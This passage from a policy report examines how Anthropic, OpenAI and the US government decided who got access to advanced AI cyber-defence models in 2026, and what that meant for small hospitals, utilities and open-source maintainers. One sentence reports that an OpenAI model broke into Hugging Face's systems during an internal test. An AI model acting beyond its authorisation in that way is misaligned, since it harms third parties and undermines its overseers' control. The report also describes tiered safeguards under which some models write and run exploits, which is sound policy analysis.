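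| Within three months of publication | 1.7%, down 0.8 points (not statistically significant) | 1.9%, down 1.2 points |
| Already in use at publication (zero-days) | 1.2%, down 0.8 points | 1.4%, down 0.9 points |

In relative terms, the zero-day share fell by about 70 percent against the Chinese firms and about 60 percent against the others, but this was not a large drop in attacks.

Suppose a firm publishes 1,000 flaws and attackers use 14 of them, or 1.4 percent. The firm then gets a better tool and publishes 2,200 flaws, and attackers again use 14. The share falls to about 0.6 percent, even though attackers are using as many flaws as before.

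Both before and after the launch, recipients published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers were already using or began using within three months. These flaws became a smaller share of the total because recipients published more flaws overall, which Mosk calls dilution. Mosk treats even the fall as only suggestive because the numbers are so small. In the three-month comparison with Chinese firms, attackers used 59 of the recipients' flaws and only eight of the Chinese firms'.

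It is still good news that attackers did not visibly use more flaws when the number published doubled. The increase might have given them twice as many ways into the systems of anyone slow to patch. More attacks were plausible, since the number of recipients' flaws with publicly available exploit code rose by about two thirds, and EPSS, a widely used forecasting system, rated the new flaws as likely to attract attackers as the old ones.

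This is only mildly reassuring. The test of the count uses the second comparison group, so it covers flaws published in April and May and misses the summer, when disclosure rose most. It rules out a doubling but not a moderate rise or fall. The catalogues also count each flaw once, whether criminals used it against one company or a thousand clinics. And Mosk follows each flaw for at most three months, while some organisations take longer than that to install a patch.

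The fall in the share of flaws that were zero-days is weaker evidence than its size suggests. If recipients were finding flaws before attackers did, the number of zero-days in their products should fall, but it stayed at around four a month. The best estimate is about 30 percent fewer than expected, with a margin of error from roughly 70 percent fewer to 80 percent more. The share falls almost automatically when AI models find more flaws, because many zero-days come to light when somebody notices an attack, whereas a flaw that a model finds by reading code is usually one that nobody is known to be using. The result does show that attackers were not known to be using the extra flaws, but whether they would have found them later is unknown. The number of zero-days might still fall, since attackers had probably prepared before the launch most of those they used in spring and summer.

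### Researchers without access

Large software makers have long relied on outsiders to find flaws. Their bug bounty programmes pay for each valid report, and thousands of people, many working alone, send in reports. None of these outside researchers had Mythos, and those who searched the recipients' code were now competing with in-house teams that had it.

Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers and teams credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on recipients' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there than would otherwise have been expected, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. Their chance of being active in a given month did not change, so they stayed in the market and moved to code where they faced less competition. Outside reports to recipients still tripled, with newcomers sending most of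 the additional ones.

The move is a small spillover, since firms without access got more attention from skilled people. Most researchers report flaws rarely, and for the 981 who had done most of their work on recipients' code, the 57 percent decline in finds there comes to about one flaw fewer per researcher every two years. Together they found perhaps 30 more flaws a month in other code, where the register was already gaining more than 3,000 a month. Part of the decline may have had nothing to do with Glasswing, because these researchers' finds in recipients' code had been gradually falling during 2025.

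Credits are also a poor measure of income. A researcher who finds as many flaws as before but earns less for each is worse off, and Mosk has not yet measured pay. In April the Internet Governance Project predicted that bounties for a bare finding would lose value, because a model could now find a critical flaw for tens of dollars. It expected programmes to pay instead for a flaw submitted with a tested patch and the steps to reproduce it. It also expected human researchers to remain better at finding flaws in business logic and in how separate systems interact. These changes would be hardest on beginners, who have traditionally started with the easy flaws.

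### Anthropic's scan of open-source software

Small institutions depend on open-source software because the commercial products they use contain a great deal of it. A flaw in a free encryption library can end up in a bank's website, a hospital's infusion pump and a town's water controls. Repairing this software is therefore how early access could help the most people who never had it.

Anthropic did much of this work itself, using Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic's staff, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (91 percent) to be real and 1,094 (62 percent) to be as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, and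 that maintainers had patched 75.

One of the 75 flaws was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that runs on billions of devices. It would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, making a fake bank site look genuine to customers. People could benefit from the repair without access to Mythos, although the makers of those devices still had to pass it on.

The low count of 75 fixes out of 530 came early. Software makers normally have 90 days before a finder publishes, and most of the reports were newer than that. Anthropic's count was also probably too low, because some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it. The November figures give a fairer picture. The next table compares the May counts for flaws of every severity, from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, with those that Anthropic (2026) published on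 its dashboard on 2 November. The later figures include flaws found by other Claude models.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged to be real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6 to 12 percent, while the number without a known patch tripled from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. The share of reports that maintainers had acknowledged fell from 91 percent in May to 71 percent in November. This suggests that some maintainers could no longer keep up even with replying, though part of the drop may come from reports that had just arrived.

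Checking and reporting flaws were also bottlenecks. More than 28,000 candidates had neither gone through an outside check nor reached a maintainer. The security firms had also confirmed about 4,000 flaws that did not go on to maintainers through that route. Some were already known, but Anthropic says that many real flaws went unreported because it lacked the capacity.

Outsiders have to take some of this on trust. In June VulnCheck pointed out that Anthropic claimed 88 published advisories while its dashboard had listed the same 27 fixed flaws for nearly three weeks. By November Anthropic listed many more. It also publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding before revealing the details, so anyone can later check that it has not changed them. Some totals fell between October and November because, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), many findings had turned out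 to be duplicates.

### The load on maintainers

Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data transfer tool with many billions of installations. His slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), divide the recent past into two periods. In the earlier one, people submitted reports that AI had made up, with nonexistent functions and a record of a crash that never happened. Because of these reports, Stenberg ended curl's bug bounty on 1 February, two months before Glasswing.

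Then the reports improved, which made maintainers' work harder. A maintainer can dismiss an invented flaw fairly quickly, but a well-written and technically correct report takes hours or days to assess. Many describe a real bug that poses no security risk, because the models are good at finding bugs but still weak at judging what an attacker could do with them. Several people run the same tools and report the same bug. The reports rarely include a fix, though for curl, writing one is usually quick once someone has confirmed the problem.

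That last detail affects where help should go. "Fixing" covers both deciding whether a flaw is real and dangerous, and changing the code. Stenberg's account suggests that deciding takes most of the time, and the Internet Governance Project had argued in April that judgement about a particular piece of software would be the scarce resource. It expected models to take over much of this checking within a few model generations, which may be soon given how fast they have improved since. During 2026 people still did most of it, and in open-source projects many of them are volunteers.

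Curl is unusually well run, but the complaint is common. A Linux Foundation survey found that low-quality AI output hits large projects hardest and that their maintainers now rank burnout as their top concern (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its findings more slowly because they needed more time to design patches. In the November count, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports had gone to maintainers without an independent check, so the maintainers did the checking. Some had asked to receive reports this way.

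So a programme meant to protect everyone's software also created a lot of unpaid work for people outside it. They would have had some of that work anyway, since anyone can now run a public model on a project and forward the output. Anthropic's reports, at least, were mostly accurate.

### What help maintainers received

Besides donating money, Anthropic partnered with Alpha-Omega to help maintainers sort incoming reports. Grants from its $35 million credit fund, according to SecurityWeek, are for patching live flaws, building processes that other projects can reuse, and finding designs that resist whole classes of attack.

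The Apache Software Foundation, which supports hundreds of open-source projects, is one example of where the help worked. Its security team first asked projects to write a threat model describing which parts matter, what the project trusts by design and what it considers out of scope. Teams from 75 projects did so. Over three days in August, the foundation scanned 230 code repositories with Claude Mythos 5, using capacity that Anthropic had donated. The scans found critical flaws, with few false alarms. According to the foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale*, scans with a threat model cost about a fifth less than scans without one, because Mythos wasted less effort on things the project had already decided.

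Each finding came with a draft patch that had gone through a separate review. The foundation ranked its reports by how people use the software rather than by severity labels alone. It wrote that a severe flaw in code that nobody reaches "is not the first thing a volunteer should spend a Saturday on". Project teams were still working through the results when the foundation described the scans, so there is no count of repairs yet.

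Patch the Planet, an initiative in which the security firm Trail of Bits submits repairs along with its bug reports, provides better evidence that draft fixes help. By August it had reported 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases, and maintainers had accepted fixes for 466 of them, or 23 percent, almost twice the share Anthropic had reached by November. The comparison is rough because the projects differ and some may have been more eager to take part, but it fits what Stenberg says about reports without fixes.

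Other programmes have made similar changes. In a pilot with Microsoft, GitHub cut thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 checked, private reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). In October, Anthropic began offering maintainers a free scanner, which would have been useful in April, when the reports started. It uses Mythos and other Claude models and sends proposed fixes with its reports (Gooding, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*).

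### Whether users installed the patches

None of these figures shows whether a hospital, a bank or a utility became safer. Mosk could see when a maker released a fix but not whether or when anyone installed it, and says the results concern disclosure and repair by makers, not the security of software in use. Anthropic gives a similar warning about its count of patched flaws.

The missing step matters because organisations were already slow to install patches before the surge, as Verizon's figures showed, and attackers now need less time to exploit a flaw. The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026). He says that keeping the details private while a patch is on its way therefore protects users less than it used to.

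How much this matters depends on the software. Microsoft bundles its repairs into a monthly update, so six times as many fixes do not mean six times as much work for the rural hospital's one IT employee. If the office computers update themselves, the hospital has probably gained a good deal from Glasswing without doing anything. But if the flaw is in an open-source library inside an infusion pump, the library's maintainer has to repair it, the pump's manufacturer has to build the repair into a new version and test it, and the hospital has to take the pump out of use to install it. Until then, the pump still has a publicly known flaw.

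To measure the benefit, a researcher would need to know which software versions a large sample of hospitals or utilities ran before and after April, and match those versions to the additional patches. Vendors that manage customers' updates and companies that scan the internet for outdated systems have some of this information.

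## OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak: selection by verification, then by subsidy

OpenAI began selecting cyber defenders two months before Anthropic did. For Project Glasswing, Anthropic chose organisations whose code mattered and then contacted them, whereas OpenAI let anyone apply for verification. OpenAI's scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, started as a pilot on 5 February alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then the company's most capable model for cyber work, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026).

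OpenAI introduced the check because neither training a model to refuse nor screening requests with classifiers can show what a user intends. A request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" may come from the programmer who wrote the code or from a thief who copied it. Trusted Access adds evidence about who is asking.

### How the check works

Individuals apply for Trusted Access on a web page by submitting a photo of a government ID, which the identity-checking company Persona processes, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). A company can ask its OpenAI representative to enrol a whole team. Researchers who need an even more permissive model can apply to an invitation-only programme. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for developers, says the company wants very few users to need Trusted Access and is still adjusting its ordinary filters.

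Once OpenAI approves a user, its classifiers block less of that user's work. The user can look for flaws, analyse malware, reverse-engineer compiled programs, write rules for detecting attacks and test patches. The classifiers still block password theft, hidden malware and attacks on other people's systems.

OpenAI also weighs what it calls trust signals, which include the purpose of the work and how much of it OpenAI can see. Customers who arrange for OpenAI to keep no record of their requests may therefore face limits on the permissive models. This could disadvantage a bank or hospital that wants such an arrangement to protect its customers' or patients' data.

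From 1 June, individuals using the most permissive models also had to turn on phishing protection for their logins, while organisations could instead confirm that their own sign-in system had it. From 1 September, every individual account in the programme needed a hardware security key, a small device that the user plugs in or taps. A key is a minor expense for a volunteer maintainer and much easier to manage than the outside audit or security certificate that a maturity rule might require.

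### The objection to deciding centrally

On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI said it was expanding Trusted Access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) reads like a reply to Anthropic, though it does not mention the company. OpenAI did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

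OpenAI argued that risk depends on the user as well as the model, so a developer that checks its users can safely serve far more of them than one that restricts the model to a short list. Staff cannot assess every legitimate defender by hand, but software can check identities in large numbers. OpenAI also thought waiting was dangerous, because attackers were already experimenting with AI and existing models could do more than they first appeared to, given enough computing power. It promised clear, objective criteria and more automation over time.

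This argument is convincing for ordinary defensive work, since a town's IT officer can pass an identity check without having to show that 100 million people depend on the town's code. It is less convincing for the most dangerous work. An ID shows who someone is but not what they will do with an exploit, and a criminal can take over a verified account, which is why OpenAI has the login rules. OpenAI conceded part of this in the same announcement, writing that models trained to be more permissive need "more restrictive deployments", so its objection to deciding centrally who gets access never fully applied to the top tier.

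OpenAI still sets the criteria, even if software applies them. The April announcement names identity verification but does not list the other signals or explain how much each counts, so a rejected applicant would have trouble working out what to change.

### What each tier allowed

By May there were three levels of access, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes as follows.

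| Access | Safeguards | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, ordinary | Standard | General work, including programming |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | More precise, for verified defenders | Code review, sorting vulnerability reports, malware analysis, writing detection rules, checking patches |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Most permissive, with stronger verification and account controls | Authorised red teaming (staging a realistic attack), penetration testing, controlled tests of exploits |

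OpenAI illustrated the difference with a critical flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The flaw had been public since December 2025, and the user in OpenAI's example asked for a working exploit to check that a repair had held. Ordinary GPT-5.5 either blocked the request or offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access built a small vulnerable server and an exploit to run against it.

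The user then asked for the exploit to run on a live website. This time GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declined and offered to check whether the user's own systems were exposed. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote the attack and tried it successfully on a practice server.

So the top tier begins roughly where the work moves from a copy to a running system. Penetration testers attack running systems with the owner's permission, but a model has no way to verify that permission, and a criminal's request would look the same. OpenAI therefore has to rely on what it knows about the tester.

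OpenAI has also moved the boundaries between tiers. In April it presented the analysis of compiled software as a special ability of GPT-5.4-Cyber, then the top tier. In May it listed the same work as something any approved member of Trusted Access could do. This matters to organisations that buy all their software, because the analysis doesn't require the source code.

### Who got the top tier

OpenAI announced five cyber models, or large updates to them, between April and December, and gave none of them to the public at first.

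| Announced in 2026 | Model | First users |
|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers |
| May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure |
| August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Individuals and organisations approved for the top tier, by then called Daybreak Red |
| November | GPT-6 Cyber | Approved Daybreak customers |
| December | GPT-6.2 Cyber | Eligible customers, with no date for wider release |

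OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists 17 organisations that had signed up to Trusted Access by 16 April. Eight are large financial firms: Bank of America, BlackRock, BNY, Citi, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and US Bank. The other nine are technology and security companies: Cisco, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike, iVerify, Nvidia, Oracle, Palo Alto Networks, SpecterOps and Zscaler. OpenAI did not say which tier each organisation is in. It described them as already world-renowned for security in their industries, which is close to the IAPS proposal's idea of keystone defenders.

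Five of the 17 were also launch partners in Glasswing: Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. OpenAI's list included no hospital, utility or local government. The first $10 million in grants, which OpenAI pays in credits for its models, was similarly skewed because applicants needed a proven record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software or critical infrastructure. The first recipients were the security companies Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits.

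OpenAI's first participants were much like Anthropic's but included more banks. The main difference was in what everyone else could use. OpenAI had trained the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, which had come out in late April. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) cites recent tests in which GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws.

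A freelance researcher with a passport could therefore use a model close to Mythos, with some filters removed, about a month after Glasswing began. Anthropic did not let individuals apply to use a Mythos model until October. For a skilled defender at a small organisation, those five months of earlier access were probably worth more than any of OpenAI's later offers. The earlier access may also help explain why Mosk found only a modest gap in disclosures between Glasswing's recipients and other large firms outside China, since the other firms could have used GPT-5.5 by May.

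The gap between the top tier and other users then widened. In June OpenAI made GPT-5.5-Cyber more capable as well as more permissive, and still limited it to vetted security companies and researchers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Astra, which followed in September, was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical", the highest cyber risk level in its safety framework. OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but keep its most advanced cyber features for a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

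GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the model was trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within limits set by a researcher. On 1 December the company opened it to eligible Amazon Web Services customers through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models (OpenAI (2026)). In April OpenAI had warned that it might limit the use of permissive models on outside platforms like Bedrock, where it can see less of who is using them and why.

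OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Cyber the same day, promising stronger performance and lower token use. Eligible customers would get early access, but OpenAI published no test results, price or general release date, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6.2 Cyber，瞄准网络安全市场* (2026), a Chinese news report.

### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

In August OpenAI reorganised the upper levels into two tiers of Daybreak, its wider cyber defence programme. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders a general model, at first GPT-5.6 Sol, and Daybreak Red adds the specially trained Cyber models. OpenAI had initially released GPT-5.6 Sol in June only to customers the Trump administration approved, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

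Blue turns off the classifiers, but the model's own training still makes it refuse some work. To measure this, OpenAI tested its models on requests for advanced attack work, such as chaining several exploits or getting past a login. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of the requests, or 2.0 percent with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which needs Red access, completed 95.0 percent. The previous Cyber model had completed 57.3 percent, and researchers had complained about its refusals.

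For this sort of work, Blue is hardly better than no approval. But OpenAI chose the requests to test exactly what Red is for, so the result doesn't count heavily against Blue. The test does not cover incident response, code review or patch checking, where the classifiers were the main obstacle.

Red also doesn't always perform better. When OpenAI asked both models to search for flaws and write them up, GPT-5.6-Cyber scored below GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently because its reports were sometimes too short. Sol also did best, within the standard limit on steps, on a hard test of turning a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full exploit. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better at finding new flaws, judging their severity, and an easier test of writing exploits. So a software company with Blue access gets most of the ability to find its own flaws, and would benefit from Red mainly when it needs proof that an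 attack works.

OpenAI itself used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in that JavaScript engine that an attacker could combine to corrupt memory and escape one of its protective barriers. OpenAI reported the Chrome problem to Google, which fixed it. The model also found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system, each of which could let an attacker gain extra privileges.

Running such a model safely takes some skill. OpenAI warns about misuse and about misalignment, where the model does something nobody authorised. This happened in July, when one of its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. OpenAI advises customers to run security work in an isolated environment without access to the open internet or sensitive live systems, to limit what the model can access, and to review its actions. A hospital with one IT employee would have to learn how to set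 that up, or keep to simpler uses such as asking Blue about a suspicious log file.

### How many organisations were using it

By early September, thousands of people across 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). This was up from hundreds of teams in April, and far more than the roughly 200 organisations Anthropic had admitted to Glasswing by June.

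The two programmes are not really comparable, though, because OpenAI's total mixes Blue with Red. A workspace is a shared team account, so a large company might have several, and the number of separate organisations could be well below 2,000. OpenAI named security companies, defence organisations and law enforcement among the users, but gave no breakdown by size or sector. The figure counts use, not just offers, but it doesn't distinguish between trying Daybreak once and using it daily.

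By OpenAI's count, its code-scanning tool, Codex Security, had helped fix more than 3,000 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities by April. A related scheme had given free scans to more than 1,000 open-source projects.

### The August withdrawals

In August five security researchers told TechCrunch that OpenAI had withdrawn their Trusted Access, according to *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*, a news summary by the market-analysis service SentiSense. OpenAI blamed a technical error, telling one of them that "this was an issue on our end", and asked those affected to verify their identity again.

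The timing made people suspicious because, the same week, OpenAI disclosed that it had put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on hold. It could not rule out that an unreleased model had reached the Critical level. It had also paused similar training on other models for about two weeks. SentiSense saw no sign that OpenAI had cut back outside access in connection with these pauses, though doing so would have been natural. OpenAI's request to verify again fits a fault in the identity system.

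Verifying again is a reasonable remedy for a mistake, but it would not help a researcher whom OpenAI had removed on purpose. That researcher would need to know the reason and have some way to dispute it. OpenAI's announcements of the programme in February, April, May and August include no appeal procedure. Anthropic's later programme at least lets rejected applicants try again. The affected researchers had apparently done nothing wrong but still lost a tool they used for work. Anyone who builds a security routine around a model that its developer can switch off runs the same risk.

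### A billion dollars for frontline defenders

A free or cheap identity check does little for a utility that can't afford to run the model. On 3 September OpenAI announced Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, a $1 billion commitment, ten times the credits that Anthropic set aside for Glasswing in April. OpenAI wanted organisations to use it up within six months, by about the start of March 2027.

The programme starts in the United States and gives priority to operators of water, wastewater and electricity systems, state and local governments, community and regional banks, nonprofits, open-source maintainers, and other organisations with few security resources. OpenAI intended to extend it to partner countries within weeks. OpenAI had already offered water systems up to $1 million in credits and help after recent attacks. The new money came alongside a training pilot run with MS-ISAC, the information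 sharing centre for state and local government.

This rule is nearly the reverse of Glasswing's. An organisation qualifies for priority because it runs an essential service and has little money, whether or not anyone else uses its code. The list oddly omits hospitals, although OpenAI mentions health systems elsewhere in the announcement. A small hospital would probably still qualify as a nonprofit or under the last category.

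OpenAI describes the $1 billion in one place as covering access, training, technical support and partnerships, and in another as subsidised access. It did not publish how the money is split among these or what share of the bill a recipient has to pay. The split matters because credits cost OpenAI only the computing power behind them, which may be much less than their face value, while OpenAI has to pay the full cost of sending a trainer to a water plant. The trainer may also be more useful than credits to an organisation with no security staff.

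### Applying, and how far the money might go

Organisations apply by filling in a form about what they protect and how credits would help them find, rank and fix vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* warns that applying does not guarantee eligibility, funding, model access, help from a partner or any particular timetable. It lists funding and model access separately, so a utility could presumably qualify for the subsidy and still not get the model it wanted. OpenAI had objected to deciding centrally who may defend themselves, but it now has to choose whose defence to fund, and the form gives no scoring rule for that choice.

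On 1 December OpenAI announced up to $25 million in AWS credits for customers in essential services, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI and AWS Expand Partnership With Cyber Models on Bedrock* (2026). At $50,000 each, that is enough for 500 organisations. Recipients must already be eligible AWS customers, and the credits expire on 31 March 2027, four months after the announcement.

The larger target is ambitious. If OpenAI spent the whole billion on grants of $50,000, it would need 20,000 recipients, ten times the number of organisations and workspaces it had approved by September. If it shared the money among 2,000, each would have to use $500,000 in six months. Anthropic's scan of the whole OpenBSD operating system cost less than $20,000, so a small water utility with no code of its own would struggle to use even $50,000. The easiest way to spend a billion dollars quickly would be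 through a few thousand organisations with plenty of code and engineers, but these are mostly not the ones OpenAI wants to put first.

In its September announcement, OpenAI gave no figure for credits used and did not promise to publish one. A total alone would not show whether the credits reached smaller institutions, since most of a billion dollars in credits could go to regional banks and software nonprofits while the smallest utilities got no further than applying. OpenAI would need to show how much each kind of organisation used, and preferably what they fixed with it.

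When OpenAI announced the AWS credits, the user it named was JPMorgan Chase, whose security team is using the Cyber models for red teaming and penetration testing. This is a sensible use, but the largest bank in the United States would have adopted the models without a subsidy.

### Access through security companies

OpenAI also plans to reach small organisations through the companies they already pay for security. Its plan for hospitals, school districts and water utilities relies partly on these managed security providers, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*.

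In August OpenAI widened its programme for such partners. Members can put Blue or Red models into their products or use them in client work, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) also reported. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists consultancies such as Accenture, EY, KPMG and PwC, and security and network companies such as CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Sophos and Cloudflare. By September the partners had announced more than 35 products and services.

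Access stays with the partner, whose staff know how to isolate the model and check its results. The customer gets an alert, a test report or a repair. This suits small hospitals for the same reasons that Anthropic's similar plan for Mythos 5, which came later that month, does.

However, TechInformed points out that the plan shifts more of the risk of poor oversight onto the intermediaries. A managed provider usually has remote access to many clients' systems, so anyone who breaks into the provider may reach all of those systems. Clients also have to pay, and OpenAI has not said how much of its subsidy will lower partners' prices. Most of the partners OpenAI named in August sell mainly to large companies.

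OpenAI also chooses the partners. Security companies fill in a form, and OpenAI contacts those whose work it considers a good fit, according to its page for applicants. A small local provider that looks after a few dozen clinics may be the firm best placed to help them, but it must first persuade OpenAI to admit it to a programme that includes companies as large as Accenture.

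## When the US government helps choose: Executive Order 14409 and the summer of 2026

Through the spring of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI largely decided for themselves who got their best cyber models, although the White House had opposed one planned expansion of Project Glasswing. On 2 June, the day Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the government a regular role in choosing. An executive order lets the president set tasks and deadlines for federal agencies, but only Congress can give them new money.

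The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is three pages long and asks AI developers to cooperate voluntarily. Ten days after the president signed it, the administration used a different law to force Anthropic to take its two newest models offline.

### How a model becomes covered

The order's special procedures apply to covered frontier models, which are those the government finds to have advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA makes that finding using a classified set of tests, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and defence officials. The score that makes a model "covered" is also classified, and the government will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*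 (2026).

The process begins when a developer asks the government whether a model it is still building is covered, but the order doesn't require developers to ask. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that the scheme will have gaps if major developers stay out, if the criteria are narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The tests also measure only cyber skills, so a model dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

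### Government first, then trusted partners

Once a model is covered, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. An earlier draft allowed up to 90, but industry representatives argued that this would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

Under the order's text, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", not before public release, as news reports often say. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) interprets this as a sequence: the government gets the model first, then a small group of partners, and only later everyone else. The order does not limit how long the partners can have the model to themselves, so organisations that are not partners could wait much longer than another 30 days.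 For example, a developer could give the government a model on 1 September and the partners the same model on 1 October, and the public might still be waiting the following spring.

The developer and the government choose the partners together, to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order does not define a trusted partner. The Congressional Research Service gives critical infrastructure companies as an example, but a security vendor or an allied government might also fit. The order also does not set a number of partners, list any criteria, or specify who decides if the developer and the government disagree.

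The stated aim is more favorable to small institutions than Glasswing's rule was, since it covers a water utility that writes no software. But it excludes almost nobody, so it gives little idea of who would be chosen when places are scarce.

### The limits of the licensing disclaimer

The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a new AI model. A developer can therefore skip the procedure without breaking the order. But the disclaimer does not remove the government's existing powers under other laws, including the export-control law that the Commerce Department used ten days later.

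Another clause states that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. Executive orders routinely include this clause, but here it means that an organisation the government turned down could not rely on the order to challenge the decision.

### The instruction to help small institutions

A separate part of the order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It gave the Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, 30 days to issue directives and other guidance that would "facilitate access" to cybersecurity tools and services for these institutions, federal agencies, and state and local authorities. The tools could include covered frontier models "where appropriate".

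Community banks welcomed this, according to American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models*. The headline overstates the order, which required CISA to issue guidance that would make access easier. Such guidance stops short of offering banks access, and a bank that is offered a model may still not use it. The order also provided no new money. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear how the government would pay for expanded tools and services for states and local authorities.

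CISA moved quickly on the parts that concerned the government itself. In early June its acting director, Nick Andersen, told a conference that the agency would give its federal partners access to an AI platform by the end of the week, Cybersecurity Dive reported. About a week later CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which covers how federal civilian agencies should decide which flaws to patch first. According to ThreatBeat's *Cyber Briefing* (2026), agencies must consider how exposed a system is, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether an attack can be automated, and how much damage an attacker could do once inside.

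Such directives generally do not apply to private organisations. A rural hospital's one IT employee could still sensibly use the four criteria to work through a long list of patches. But the criteria only help with patching, and the order also called for help in getting tools.

There is little public evidence that CISA had gone further by December and arranged access to a covered model for small hospitals, banks or utilities. A delay would not be surprising, because the agency had lost many of its AI security experts and there are thousands of small institutions to reach. The words "where appropriate" also allow CISA to conclude that a hospital is better off with a simpler tool, which may well be true for a hospital with no security staff.

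### Gold Eagle, the vulnerability clearinghouse

Small institutions might gain more from another part of the order. It gave the Treasury, working with the NSA, CISA and others, 30 days to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. This central office would coordinate scanning for vulnerabilities, check the findings, decide which to fix first and help distribute patches. A hospital could benefit from the clearinghouse without using an AI model.

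The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse in mid-July under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it with companies that volunteer. Reports arrive through VINCE, an existing online system at Carnegie Mellon University, which houses the coordination centre CERT/CC. AI-assisted software sorts and ranks the reports and passes them to CERT/CC, whose staff may then coordinate a fix with the maker of the affected product. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, adds that Gold Eagle is meant to get checked findings to the operators of affected systems faster. Gold Eagle does not replace companies' own disclosure programmes.

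There is a real need for a clearinghouse, given the backlog of unchecked findings from Anthropic's open-source scan and the duplicate reports that maintainers receive. Cybersecurity Dive asked experts about Gold Eagle a month after its launch for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and has long worked on vulnerability disclosure, said that a clearinghouse that checked findings, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected would have "real value if it is executed well".

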